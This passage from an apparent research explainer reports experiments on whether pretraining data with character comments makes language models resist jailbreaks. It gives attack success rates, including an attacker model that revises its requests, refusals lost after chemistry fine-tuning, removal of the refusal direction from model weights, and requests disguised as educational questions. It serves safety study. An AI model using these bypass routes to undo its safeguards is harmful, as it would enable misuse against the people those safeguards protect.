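All three versions with comments resisted jailbreaks better on average than the two without, and they refused harmless requests about as often. Adding the comments only in the final stage worked at least as well as adding them from the start, so the jailbreak results give no reason to begin early. Tice and colleagues found much the same with late additions.

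The average combines attacks with very different success rates. Across the five versions, plain harmful requests and role-play templates each succeeded less than 1% of the time, while the language model that revised its requests succeeded 45% of the time. The comments generally helped most against the stronger attacks, but this one was an exception. An attacker with modest resources and 12 attempts could therefore still break these models often, whatever their pretraining data.

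The benefit also depended on post-training. The researchers had rewritten the answers in their post-training conversations to match the character in the comments. With the original answers, the average attack success rate for the version that saw the comments twice rose from 12% to 39%. The rewritten answers also helped the versions without comments, but less.

On ordinary questions, early comments did make a difference. Minder and colleagues gave the models moral dilemmas in which one of the two actions was risky, such as hiding fabricated results in a drug trial. The version with comments throughout chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary version, while comments in the final stage alone brought no improvement. In smaller models with less pretraining, this advantage was only about two points, whereas the advantage against jailbreaks was about the same as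 in the larger models. These experiments suggest that scale makes a model's values easier to shape, but they don't suggest the same for its robustness.

Some of the effect appeared only after post-training. On a multiple-choice test of the constitution, the base model with comments throughout scored 52.1% and the ordinary one 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. After identical post-training, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%. In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model with comments still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never did. So the finished assistant retained something it had learned only in pretraining.

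Resistance to harmful requests was much easier to remove than these values. Minder and colleagues trained the finished models further on 60,000 chemistry examples. Direct harmful requests then succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, up from about 2%, and including comments from the start gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. Maini and colleagues had found that pretraining data protected refusals during further training. However, they used different data, a different recipe and maths instead of chemistry, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

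Removing the refusal direction from the models' weights also destroyed their resistance, and the versions with comments lost the most. Minder and colleagues suggest that a clearer internal representation of harm is easier to target by editing the weights. This attack requires access to the weights, which anyone who downloads an open model has but an outsider who plants an email does not.

Choosing data can also create a weakness. In preliminary tests, the same team found that the model from *Safety Pretraining* did badly against harmful requests disguised as educational questions. They suspected that rewriting harmful text as lessons had taught the model to treat an educational context as safe.

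### Putting attacks into pretraining

The refusal dialogues by Maini and colleagues come close to putting attacks into the pretraining text, but the users in them mostly ask outright for something harmful. To learn about trickery, a model would need examples in which somebody disguises the request or hides it in an email. The image experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since robustness from adversarial pretraining carried over well to new kinds of photos.

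Soichiro Kumano and colleagues studied a simple version of this mathematically in work presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Their model is a single-layer transformer with only linear attention. It takes some labelled examples of a classification task, then labels a new input without changing its weights. They pretrain it on many such tasks while an attacker alters the inputs. They prove that, under their assumptions about the data, the model can then handle new tasks robustly from clean examples alone, without any further adversarial training.

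The pretrained model manages this by relying on the features of a task that an attacker can't easily overturn. An invented case shows why that helps. Suppose that each input has one strong feature, which averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 100 weak features, which average +0.1 and −0.1. An ordinary learner might weight each feature by its average. For an input from the first class, its score is then

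$$1\times1+100\times(0.1\times0.1)=2$$

An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 lowers this score by 0.2 × (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 2.2, so the learner answers incorrectly. A learner that uses only the strong feature starts with a lower score of 1 but loses only 0.2, so it still answers correctly.

This robustness lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the weak features contain real information and a model that ignores them will make more mistakes when the strong feature is noisy or missing. Kumano and colleagues identify this loss of accuracy as an open problem, along with the larger number of examples that robust learning requires.

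Their model is very different from an assistant that reads email. It has one layer, and the theorem relies on limits to how far an attacker can change each feature. Someone who forges an email can copy the sender's name, tone and layout, which are the features a reader would normally trust most.
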